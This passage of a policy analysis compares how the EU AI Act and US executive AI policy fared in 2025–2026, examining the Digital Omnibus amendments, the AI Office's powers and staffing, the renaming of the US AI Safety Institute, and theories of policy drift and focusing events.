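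The AI Act contains procedures of this kind, such as the burden of proof on companies whose models cross the computing threshold and the Scientific Panel's right to issue formal warnings. A Commission with no interest in the frontier-risk experts' views would still receive the companies' notifications and the panel's warnings, though neither procedure guarantees that the experts get their way.

Terry Moe, who studied the design of American agencies in the same years, put more weight on the fear of losing power. A group that wins today expects its opponents to run the agency one day, so it asks for detailed duties, fixed deadlines and officials whom politicians cannot easily dismiss, even if the agency works less well. Its opponents usually have a say in the design too, and they use it to keep the agency weak.

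Moe's account suggests limits to what the experts secured in Brussels. They got detailed duties and deadlines, but the Future of Life Institute had asked for an independent agency and got the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The law protects the office's tasks better than its staff, because the Commission's leaders can move those staff, change the office's priorities or tell it to be lenient with companies without amending the Act.

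The US AI Safety Institute lacked even the first kind of protection because no statute established it. The Secretary of Commerce could change its name, purpose and priorities, and did so in June 2025.

### The American reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on AI, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes it in a single line, as the fifty-ninth of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. The document gives no reason for ending a policy that agencies had spent more than a year carrying out.

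The line was deliberate. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, noted that it kept a campaign promise and that the Republican platform had called for faster AI research and deployment. Some supporters saw it as a defeat for frontier-risk experts in particular. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former technology chief of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked hard for. "Decels" is slang for people who want to slow AI down.

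President Trump also froze pending regulations that day, which stopped agencies from issuing the unfinished rules. He told the directors of two White House councils to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which dealt with AI alone. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The president's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto had to identify every action taken under Biden's order that might obstruct that policy. The special adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Bloomberg Government described as a longtime critic of technology regulation. Agencies then had to suspend, revise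 or rescind those actions, so far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they could do so. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, which had been created to study the dangers of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) put its staff at about 30 and described its future as in doubt. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quoted him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The center stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology and continued to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new duties included representing the United States against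 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", potentially including Europe's rules.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Both readings fit the announcement, because the testing continued but the government wanted it to serve national security and American industry.

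The action plan followed on 23 July. It directed agencies to cut regulation that might hold back AI, but also to build what Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* calls an "AI evaluations ecosystem". Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department would keep working with frontier developers on national security risks, particularly chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These are among the dangers Biden's order had listed. Arnold & Porter's description does not mention loss of human control, the danger most specific to frontier-risk experts.

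The administration was just as critical of Biden's policy in December 2025, when another order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the revocation as ending "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

### What lapsed and what survived

The parts of Biden's AI policy had different legal foundations, so their fates offer a rough test of the legal-form explanation inside one country.

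| Part of the policy | Foundation | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs and safety test results | Executive Order 14110, citing the Defense Production Act | Ended on 20 January |
| Quarterly reporting by AI developers | Proposed rule | Frozen on 20 January |
| Reports on foreign customers training large models in American clouds | Proposed rule | Frozen on 20 January |
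| Guidance on the government's own use of AI | Budget office memoranda | Revision ordered within 60 days |
| Completed guidelines and technical tools | Finished agency work | Mostly left in place, subject to review |
| AI Safety Institute | Older powers of the Commerce Department | Kept, then renamed in June |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with the institute | Kept |

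The clearest loss was compulsory reporting. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to submit safety test results ended on 20 January. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the repeal itself had little substantive impact because agencies had essentially completed the tasks in Biden's order. That is fair for the reports and guidelines, most of which were already public, but it understates the loss of the reporting duty, which was supposed to continue with every new model and mattered more to frontier-risk experts than most of the finished documents.

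*Presidential Exit* (2018), a law journal article written during the first Trump administration, uses the term "symbolic exit" for cases in which a president announces a withdrawal and leaves agencies, Congress or later orders to complete it. The reviews of January 2025 resemble this, since agencies still had to decide what to undo. The end of compulsory reporting, by contrast, took effect on the first day.

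The institute survived the order's revocation because the order was not its legal basis, although Bloomberg Government reported that the order had prompted its creation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* explains that the Commerce Department set up the institute under existing powers. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, also noted the institute's separate legal foundation. Revoking the order did not cancel the institute's voluntary testing agreements either.

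This pattern fits the legal-form explanation imperfectly. Because of how the institute was founded, revoking the order did not automatically close it. But the president could still have told the Commerce Department to close it the next day, as Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged, and he chose to keep it. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told the IAPP that much of Biden's order resembled orders from the first Trump administration, and that he did not expect the new administration to want advanced models in hostile hands. On this view, the institute survived because the new administration had its own use for it.

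Export controls also show the danger of relying on legal form. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the trained parameters of AI models. Unlike the reporting rule, it was already law, with a compliance date of 15 May. Days before companies had to comply, the official in charge of export controls told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A published regulation therefore gave little protection once the officials responsible for enforcing it opposed it, and a statute might also have gone unenforced without any vote to repeal it.

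President Trump initially spared Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on building data centres, and Frazier thought this might reflect Trump's wish to see the AI sector grow. Trump revoked it on 23 July and replaced it with his own order, according to notes to the U.S. Code. The two Biden AI orders were equally easy to cancel, but this one lasted six months longer, apparently because Trump liked its aims.

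### Why presidents leave most orders alone

The ease of revoking an executive order does not by itself explain the outcome, because presidents do not revoke most of the orders they inherit. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents had revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's on taking office, and President Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. The 78 documents Trump revoked in January 2025, by the White House's later count, included memoranda as well as orders, but the scale was still exceptional.

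Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, looked for patterns in revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. The study estimated how long orders last using survival analysis, a statistical method that doctors use to estimate how long patients live. Four things affected an order's lifespan: how politically damaging it was for the president who issued it, whether that president agreed with Congress at the time, how strong a basis the order had in statute, and whether the current president agrees with the one who issued it.

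By these measures Biden's order had poor prospects. A president from the other party replaced him, and critics had disputed the use of the Defense Production Act from the start. The order's one advantage was that Biden issued it while Republicans controlled the House. Orders from periods of divided government tend to last longer, perhaps because presidents moderate them to avoid a fight with Congress. *Between Two Fires* also finds that presidents change fewer orders when they face an opposing or united Congress or high public disapproval, but in January 2025 President Trump's own party controlled Congress. An order's legal form made revocation possible, but politics played a large part in whether it happened.

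In *Persistent unilateral action*, Foster questions whether legal form matters much at all. Foster accepts that laws last longer than executive orders, but argues that this may be because the groups that can win a law are stronger to begin with. A group too weak to get a law through Congress gets an order instead, and is still too weak to defend it when a hostile president takes office. A strong group gets a law and later uses the same strength to defend it. Researchers would then find that laws outlast orders even if laws were just as easy to repeal.

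Foster sets this out in a model with two rounds of policymaking. In each round, opposing groups spend resources to influence Congress and the president. A group's resources are B = α + βF(x), where α is the group's initial strength, F(x) measures how far existing policy x favours the group, and β is how much a favourable policy adds to its strength. If β is small, a weak group that wins an order stays weak and loses it in the second round. If β is large, the policy itself creates new defenders, and even an order can survive a hostile president.

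American cannabis policy is Foster's example of a large β. The Obama administration told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal drug law against cannabis markets that states had legalised. Those markets grew into an industry with money and allies. President Trump's attorney general rescinded the instructions in January 2018, but two years later enforcement did not appear to have resumed. By contrast, presidents have repeatedly imposed and lifted a ban on foreign aid to organisations that provide or promote abortion, because neither the ban nor its removal created a constituency strong enough to keep it in place.

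The AI Safety Institute looks more like the cannabis case. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead a coalition of more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Congress had not done so when President Trump took office, yet the institute survived. Compulsory reporting had no comparable group of defenders, and some Republicans in Congress attacked its legal basis. The support each part had therefore explains the American pattern about as well as its legal basis does, and explains the institute's survival rather better.

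Foster's argument is harder to apply to Europe. The AI Act passed the Parliament by a large majority and had supporters who cared about consumer protection, discrimination and copyright. Frontier-risk experts were only a small part of that coalition and would probably have struggled to win a law on catastrophic risk alone. A defender of the legal-form explanation can say that legal form helped these experts because stronger groups passed an Act that included duties for the most capable models, and opponents now need a majority in three institutions to remove those duties. Foster's model shows that laws could outlast orders even without legal protection, but not that the protection has no effect.

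### An ordinary law that the EU could amend

The main objection is that the AI Act is ordinary legislation, which the EU has already amended. The Digital Omnibus, which mainly postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The original Act took just over three years from the Commission's proposal to the Council's approval. Both laws went through the same procedure, but the institutions largely agreed on what they wanted from the Omnibus.

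Tsebelis's theory predicts this. In the earlier example, three players with ideals of 3, 5 and 8 could not agree to weaken rules that stood at 6. Suppose the strictest player comes to prefer 4. All three then want weaker rules, so requiring three signatures no longer prevents the change. Adding more players with ideals between 3 and 5 would make no difference. Tsebelis calls such players absorbed, because they would accept any change the others agree on. The procedure therefore protects a law when the people who must change it disagree, but gives little protection if they change their minds together.

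This weakens the claim that European law entrenched the experts' gains, but part of it still holds. In the example, the player at 5 will not accept rules below 4, since 4 is as far from its ideal as the existing law at 6. The player closest to the existing law therefore limits how far the others can go, so an amendment is likely to be narrower than its strongest supporters want. President Trump faced no such limit. He could have kept the parts of Biden's order he liked, but he chose to revoke all of it.

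The delay also mattered because the old text stayed in force for eight months while companies, campaigners and experts could see the proposal and lobby over it. Americans had no such period before the revocation in January 2025. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House official who helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told the IAPP that the revocation might embolden companies to pause safety work and to resist the guidance that the EU was then drafting for its own Act. European procedure could not stop that pressure, but it gave those who opposed it time to respond.

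Legal form deserves much of the credit for preserving the duties for the most capable models if the Commission or a group of governments asked to cut them and others blocked the cut. If nobody with the power to change those duties wanted to, they would have survived under almost any procedure, and their survival is little evidence of the value of having them in a regulation.

Legal form also affects how easily a policy can be restored. In 2026 President Trump signed a new order on advanced AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked. He could bring them back as quickly as he had ended them. If the EU cut the duties it imposes for the most capable models, restoring them would take a new Commission proposal and majorities in the Parliament and the Council.

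## The case that Europe is declining more slowly

The EU's procedure for amending laws makes the AI Act hard to repeal, but opponents can still weaken it by postponing its dates, adding exceptions, leaving its supervisor short of staff or giving the supervisor other work. If the slow-decline explanation is right, European leaders lost interest in catastrophic risk at about the same time as American ones, and the amendment procedure affected only how they acted on this. The duties for the most capable models would then be among the last to go, because cutting them takes the most votes and attracts the most attention.

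This explanation is compatible with nearly all of the argument about legal form, and it fits much of Europe's recent history. Between September 2024 and July 2026, European leaders called for lighter regulation, the Commission withdrew a planned AI law, and the EU amended the AI Act before most of it applied.

### How a law can weaken while its text stands

In 2004 the political scientist Jacob Hacker tried to explain why American families were bearing more economic risk even though Congress had repealed few large social programmes. He attributed much of the change to policy drift, in which programmes protected people less well because Congress did not update them as jobs and families changed. The federal minimum wage is a familiar example. Congress sets it in dollars, so inflation reduces its value every year that Congress does not raise it. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a programme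 can therefore weaken it just by blocking updates.

Hacker expected the form of a decline to depend on how hard it is to pass a new law and how hard it is to change how officials run the existing policy.

| | Officials' practice is hard to change | Officials' practice is easy to change |
|---|---|---|
| New laws are hard to pass | Drift | Conversion |
| New laws are easier to pass | Layering | Repeal or replacement |

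In conversion, officials turn an existing policy or agency to a new purpose. In layering, lawmakers add new rules beside the old ones, eventually changing how the whole policy works. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen included both in a wider theory of gradual change in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). If new EU laws are usually hard to pass, the legislative procedure protects the AI Act's text but also makes drift and conversion the most likely ways for the Act to weaken.

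The computing threshold could cause drift. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, it was close to the amount of computation used to train the largest models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grew fourfold a year, the largest training runs in late 2026 would use roughly 60 times the threshold. More models would cross the threshold every year, and unless the AI Office grew as fast, it would have less time for each. The threshold also counts only computation used in training, so a company can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before replying without bringing it any closer to the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, but only if officials notice it and decide to act.

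The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, is an example of layering. It requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where companies may skip some of the Act's high-risk requirements because a product-safety law already gives equal protection. The original requirements remain in the Act, with a list of exceptions added alongside them.

The AI Office may also be undergoing some conversion. In April 2026 it held the first meeting of an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, and in July it published what more than 100 experts thought Europe should do to become more competitive, sovereign and secure in the field, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). Frontier-risk experts had wanted a supervisor, but the office also advises on how Europe can catch up. Its purpose has not changed, since the Commission gave it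 both jobs when it created the office in January 2024. The danger is that the balance between the two jobs can shift without a vote.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examined what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but later Congresses added new ones, because the groups that wanted them were still organised and the public, which had gained from the reform, was not. Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. Patashnik concluded that a reform is safest once it has changed who has power and what companies have invested in. The AI Act's high-risk duties were vulnerable by that test, because the EU postponed them before any company had to comply.

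### From safety to competitiveness

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. The Council had approved the AI Act less than four months earlier. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that this approach to technology companies held back innovation, and that Europe needed to invest an extra €750–800 billion a year. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made competitiveness the main theme of her second term, which began that December.

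The change was most visible at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had started the series in November 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the French hosts dropped "safety" from the title. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He criticised European digital regulation and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment and promised to cut red tape, and President Macron also called for simpler rules.

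Within a day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement, which is plausible because the proposal had been stuck for more than two years. Still, the withdrawal removed one of the few ways AI companies might have been made to pay for harm without a regulator acting.

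American trade policy added pressure. Later that February President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. A joint trade statement in August committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and in November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. The Commission repeatedly said its laws were not negotiable. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered, since many European companies and governments wanted lighter rules for their own reasons.

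In June 2025 Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause in the AI Act. In a letter on 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, and the GPAI duties began on schedule in August.

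After that refusal, the main demands concerned the high-risk rules. In September Draghi called for pausing them until their drawbacks were clearer, but said the Code of Practice had helped clarify what developers had to do. France and Germany backed a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules on 18 November, one day before the Commission published its proposal.

In the July exchange, powerful European companies asked for a delay to the GPAI duties and did not get one, even though the Commission was promising simpler rules everywhere else. This is the best test of the duties in this period, and it does not fit the slow-decline explanation well. It also gives little support to the legal-form explanation, since the Parliament and the Council never had to block a change that the Commission refused to propose.

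### What the Commission proposed

In its proposal of 19 November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus as a response to delays. Governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements were late. The Commission estimated that its changes would save businesses and administrations between €297 million and €433 million.

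The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, with no real options to compare. It relied mainly on its own analysis and on consultations, which included 718 responses in spring 2025 and 513 in the autumn. It reported that respondents broadly wanted a simpler application of the EU's digital rules. Companies that bear the costs of a rule have more reason to respond than people whom the rule might protect, so this is weak evidence of what Europeans in general wanted.

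The Parliament and the Council changed the proposal in several places.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | Once the Commission confirms that standards or other guidance are ready, with a latest possible date | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Duty moves from companies to the Commission and governments | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
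| Registering systems in high-risk areas that companies judge not to be high-risk | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
| AI in machinery | No special treatment | Mostly moves to the EU's machinery law |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six extra months | Four extra months, to 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibitions | None | AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
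| AI Office's powers over AI systems | The Commission would define them later | The law sets them out in detail |

The final version was in some respects stricter than the Commission's draft. It kept the registration requirement and a duty on companies to support AI training, and it added prohibitions even though the law's official purpose was simplification. On machinery, it was less strict than the draft.

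The Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That was 100 fewer votes in favour than the original Act received, and more than three times as many abstentions. The Council agreed on 29 June. The Omnibus was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later. Without it, most of the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August.

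### The high-risk duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, delays two sets of duties under the Act. The duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Both sets include requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

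The postponement also makes some exemptions permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, once one unit has been lawfully sold, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt on these terms. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

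The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A component that only helps the user, improves performance or saves time no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

These losses fall mainly on the AI-ethics and civil-rights camp. They support the claim that the EU as a whole has turned towards lighter regulation, but they do not affect the duties for the most capable models.

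### What the AI Office gained

The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that are, or form part of, the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office also has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, or on a model from another company in the same corporate group. ChatGPT is one such system, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. If a retailer builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority normally supervises it.

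National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas even when the same company provides both the model and the system. These areas include AI in products with their own safety laws, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

For the systems it supervises, the office can:

- demand documents and explanations, and order a company to give it access to a system;
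- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection;
- make a company's promises legally binding;
- order a company to comply, restrict or withdraw a system, and impose fines;
- impose additional penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to obey.

The office can also recover the cost of its work from companies that break the rules. If a national authority asks the office to investigate a suspected breach, the office has four months to say whether it will act.

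Some of this may matter for frontier risk, because dangerous behaviour often appears in finished products. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office has over GPAI models themselves: requesting information, evaluating a model, and requiring measures up to withdrawing it from the market. These do not include inspecting a company's premises. Under the Omnibus, however, the office can enter the European premises of a company that sells a chatbot as part of an inquiry into the chatbot.

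### The GPAI chapter

The Omnibus changes one paragraph of the chapter on GPAI models. Article 56 of the original Act let the Commission formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Omnibus removes that power but still requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. Companies can still rely on a code the Commission has judged adequate.

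The official reason for dropping formal approval is that codes have too little legal effect to need it. The change could also be read as a concession to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, because approval might have given the Code more weight against them, though the original Act never made clear how much. The Commission keeps a separate power in the same article to set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

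The Omnibus left the rest of the chapter unchanged, including the 10^25 threshold and the duties in Article 55. It also kept the fines for developers and the date from which the Commission could impose them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that those powers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

Two changes elsewhere in the Act slightly affect GPAI models. Developers may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias. A new sentence in Article 64 requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act.

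### The AI Office's staff and money

The sentence on resources applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any specific amount of funding. Underfunding is the most likely cause of drift in the rules for frontier models, because the companies under supervision are among the richest in the world and supervising them is technical work.

The AI Office has grown since December 2024, when it had around 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on carrying out the AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people working on the Act within a year. By the spring or summer of 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. These figures come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology,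 cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A Polish member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after reports about Anthropic's Mythos model. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit's staff at 36 in late July.

On either count, the unit is far smaller than one outside estimate suggests it will need to be. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that works on AI policy, recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. Starting from 36 in August 2026, the AI Office would have to add about 36 people a year, equal to the unit's present size, to reach that number by the beginning of 2030. Pour Demain favours strong supervision and its figure is a forecast, so it is more useful as a rough guide to the scale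 of the shortage than as a precise target.

The EU AI Office has difficulty with both funding and hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million with the British government's initial £100 million for its AI Safety Institute. The EU was therefore spending less than half as much on an office with a wider job, since the British institute tests models but does not enforce a law. The article also found that at least two of the office's staff had left for the institute in 2025.

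The Omnibus could make the shortage worse. The Commission estimated in its proposal that the office's new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. That leaves 38 posts to fill just for supervising AI systems and running a test environment for companies. If the EU does not pay for them, the office will have to take people from other work, possibly including evaluating frontier models. Christoph also warned that the new responsibilities would add to the office's resource problems.

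The Commission seems to accept that it needs more people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was recruiting for the office as enforcement began. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission still faced criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, Uuk reported that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

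These figures point to a danger of drift, but they do not show a decline. A government quietly abandoning its rules would probably freeze or cut the supervisor's staff, whereas the AI Office grew by about 65% between December 2024 and mid-2026. So far, that growth looks too slow to keep up with the number and capability of the models.

### Evidence against a decline

The main reply to the slow-decline explanation is that the EU could easily have weakened the frontier rules but did not. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models began, and one more line in it could have moved that date. Lawmakers were already rewriting the Act's timetable and had a majority for postponement, and leading companies had asked for the postponement to cover the GPAI duties.

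The Omnibus disappointed critics who think the EU regulates too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself more time. The complaint was mainly about the high-risk rules, which Raposo considers excessive. But if the Omnibus disappointed advocates of deregulation even on those rules, it is hard to describe it as a European version of President Trump's revocation of Biden's order.

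By the autumn of 2026, European leaders were also talking about safety again, after talking mostly about investment in Paris twenty months earlier. Uuk reported that Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the EU's rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition. The EU backed a plan by Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If European leaders were following the American path more slowly, they would probably not have returned to safety so soon, although speeches commit them to little and the proposed body does not yet exist.

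Defenders of the slow-decline explanation can argue that the Omnibus set a precedent by showing that the EU will postpone parts of the AI Act when companies complain and preparations run late, and that it could postpone the frontier rules next. They can also argue that the experts had already lost ground in ways that an amending law does not show, for instance when drafters softened successive versions of the Code of Practice. Both points are reasonable, but the first is a prediction and the second is about the experts' access and effect, not whether the rules survived.

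As an account of which rules have survived, the slow-decline explanation is right about the high-risk duties but, so far, wrong about the duties for the most capable models. European politics did turn towards competitiveness, and civil-rights experts lost far more as a result than frontier-risk experts did. The staff shortage is the best remaining evidence that the frontier rules could become less effective later.

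### Revisions still to come

The amended Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Several reviews could reopen it around then. The Commission is carrying out a "Digital Fitness Check" of the EU's digital laws as a whole. By August 2028 it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and a year later it must report on the entire Act.

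The Omnibus set no date for revisiting the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission can still change it by delegated act. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. A higher threshold would not necessarily be a retreat. If the largest training runs have grown as fast as Epoch AI's estimate implies, raising it to 10^26 would let a small office concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous. It would also exempt the developers of somewhat smaller models from safety testing and incident reporting, unless the Commission designated those models individually.

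The Commission's power to update the threshold is easier to remove than the threshold itself. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before it expires. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. A majority in either one could therefore leave the threshold fixed at 10^25, and even an update that frontier-risk experts wanted would then need a new law.

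## The case that AI incidents matter more than legal form

In 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order and renamed the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 the same administration was signing new agreements to test frontier models before release, and in June its export controls led Anthropic to take its two best models offline. Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI in the meantime. The main change was in the technology. In April Anthropic had announced a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely.

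According to the events explanation, governments listen to frontier-risk experts when danger looks near and stop when it looks distant, whatever legal form their policies take. The best evidence comes from the United States in 2026, when policy moved back towards testing even though the president, the majority in Congress and the available legal powers were the same as in 2025. Comparing 2024 with 2025 is less useful because the policy reversal could have come from either the change of president or the weakness of an executive order.

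European history also fits the events explanation, since the binding duties for GPAI models followed ChatGPT's launch and the alarm had faded by the Paris summit of February 2025. Defenders of this explanation can accept that laws are harder to repeal than executive orders. They claim that alarm gets a law passed and later enforced, so experts who have a law but no recent alarm will find that officials have other priorities.

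### Focusing events, policy windows and the attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described this pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle, using pollution as his main example. At first a problem worries specialists but not the public. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that the government can fix the problem. As people gradually learn what a solution would cost, they lose interest, and the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when a problem hurts only a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. AI fits the second condition well, since the companies and users who would bear the cost of caution are numerous and rich.

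The political scientist John Kingdon asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why Washington takes up some subjects and ignores others. He described three streams that run mostly independently: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. When the streams come together, a "policy window" briefly opens. Specialists can then attach a proposal to the problem that has officials' attention, but usually only if they have already drafted it.

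In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Bills on liability for oil spills had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and one became law seventeen months later. But Birkland found that a disaster does little to change policy without an organised group to make use of it. Scientists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, while hurricanes largely lacked one.

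Jess Whittlestone applied similar reasoning to AI in a November 2025 essay, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote that policymakers' interest in AI safety had "waxed and waned dramatically", perhaps partly because of changes of government and a stronger sense of competition. She advised advocates to keep making their case, to look for proposals that also serve governments' other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks, and to write blueprints for rules that were not yet politically possible. She suggested that a prominent failure or a startling new capability might revive interest within months, and Anthropic announced such a capability five months later.

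However, officials can read an alarming event in more than one way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and US officials treated it as a reason to speed up. To show that events raise the experts' influence, it is therefore not enough that a new policy followed an alarm. The experts, or people who share their view of the problem, should also have more say after the event.

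### Mythos and the testing agreements

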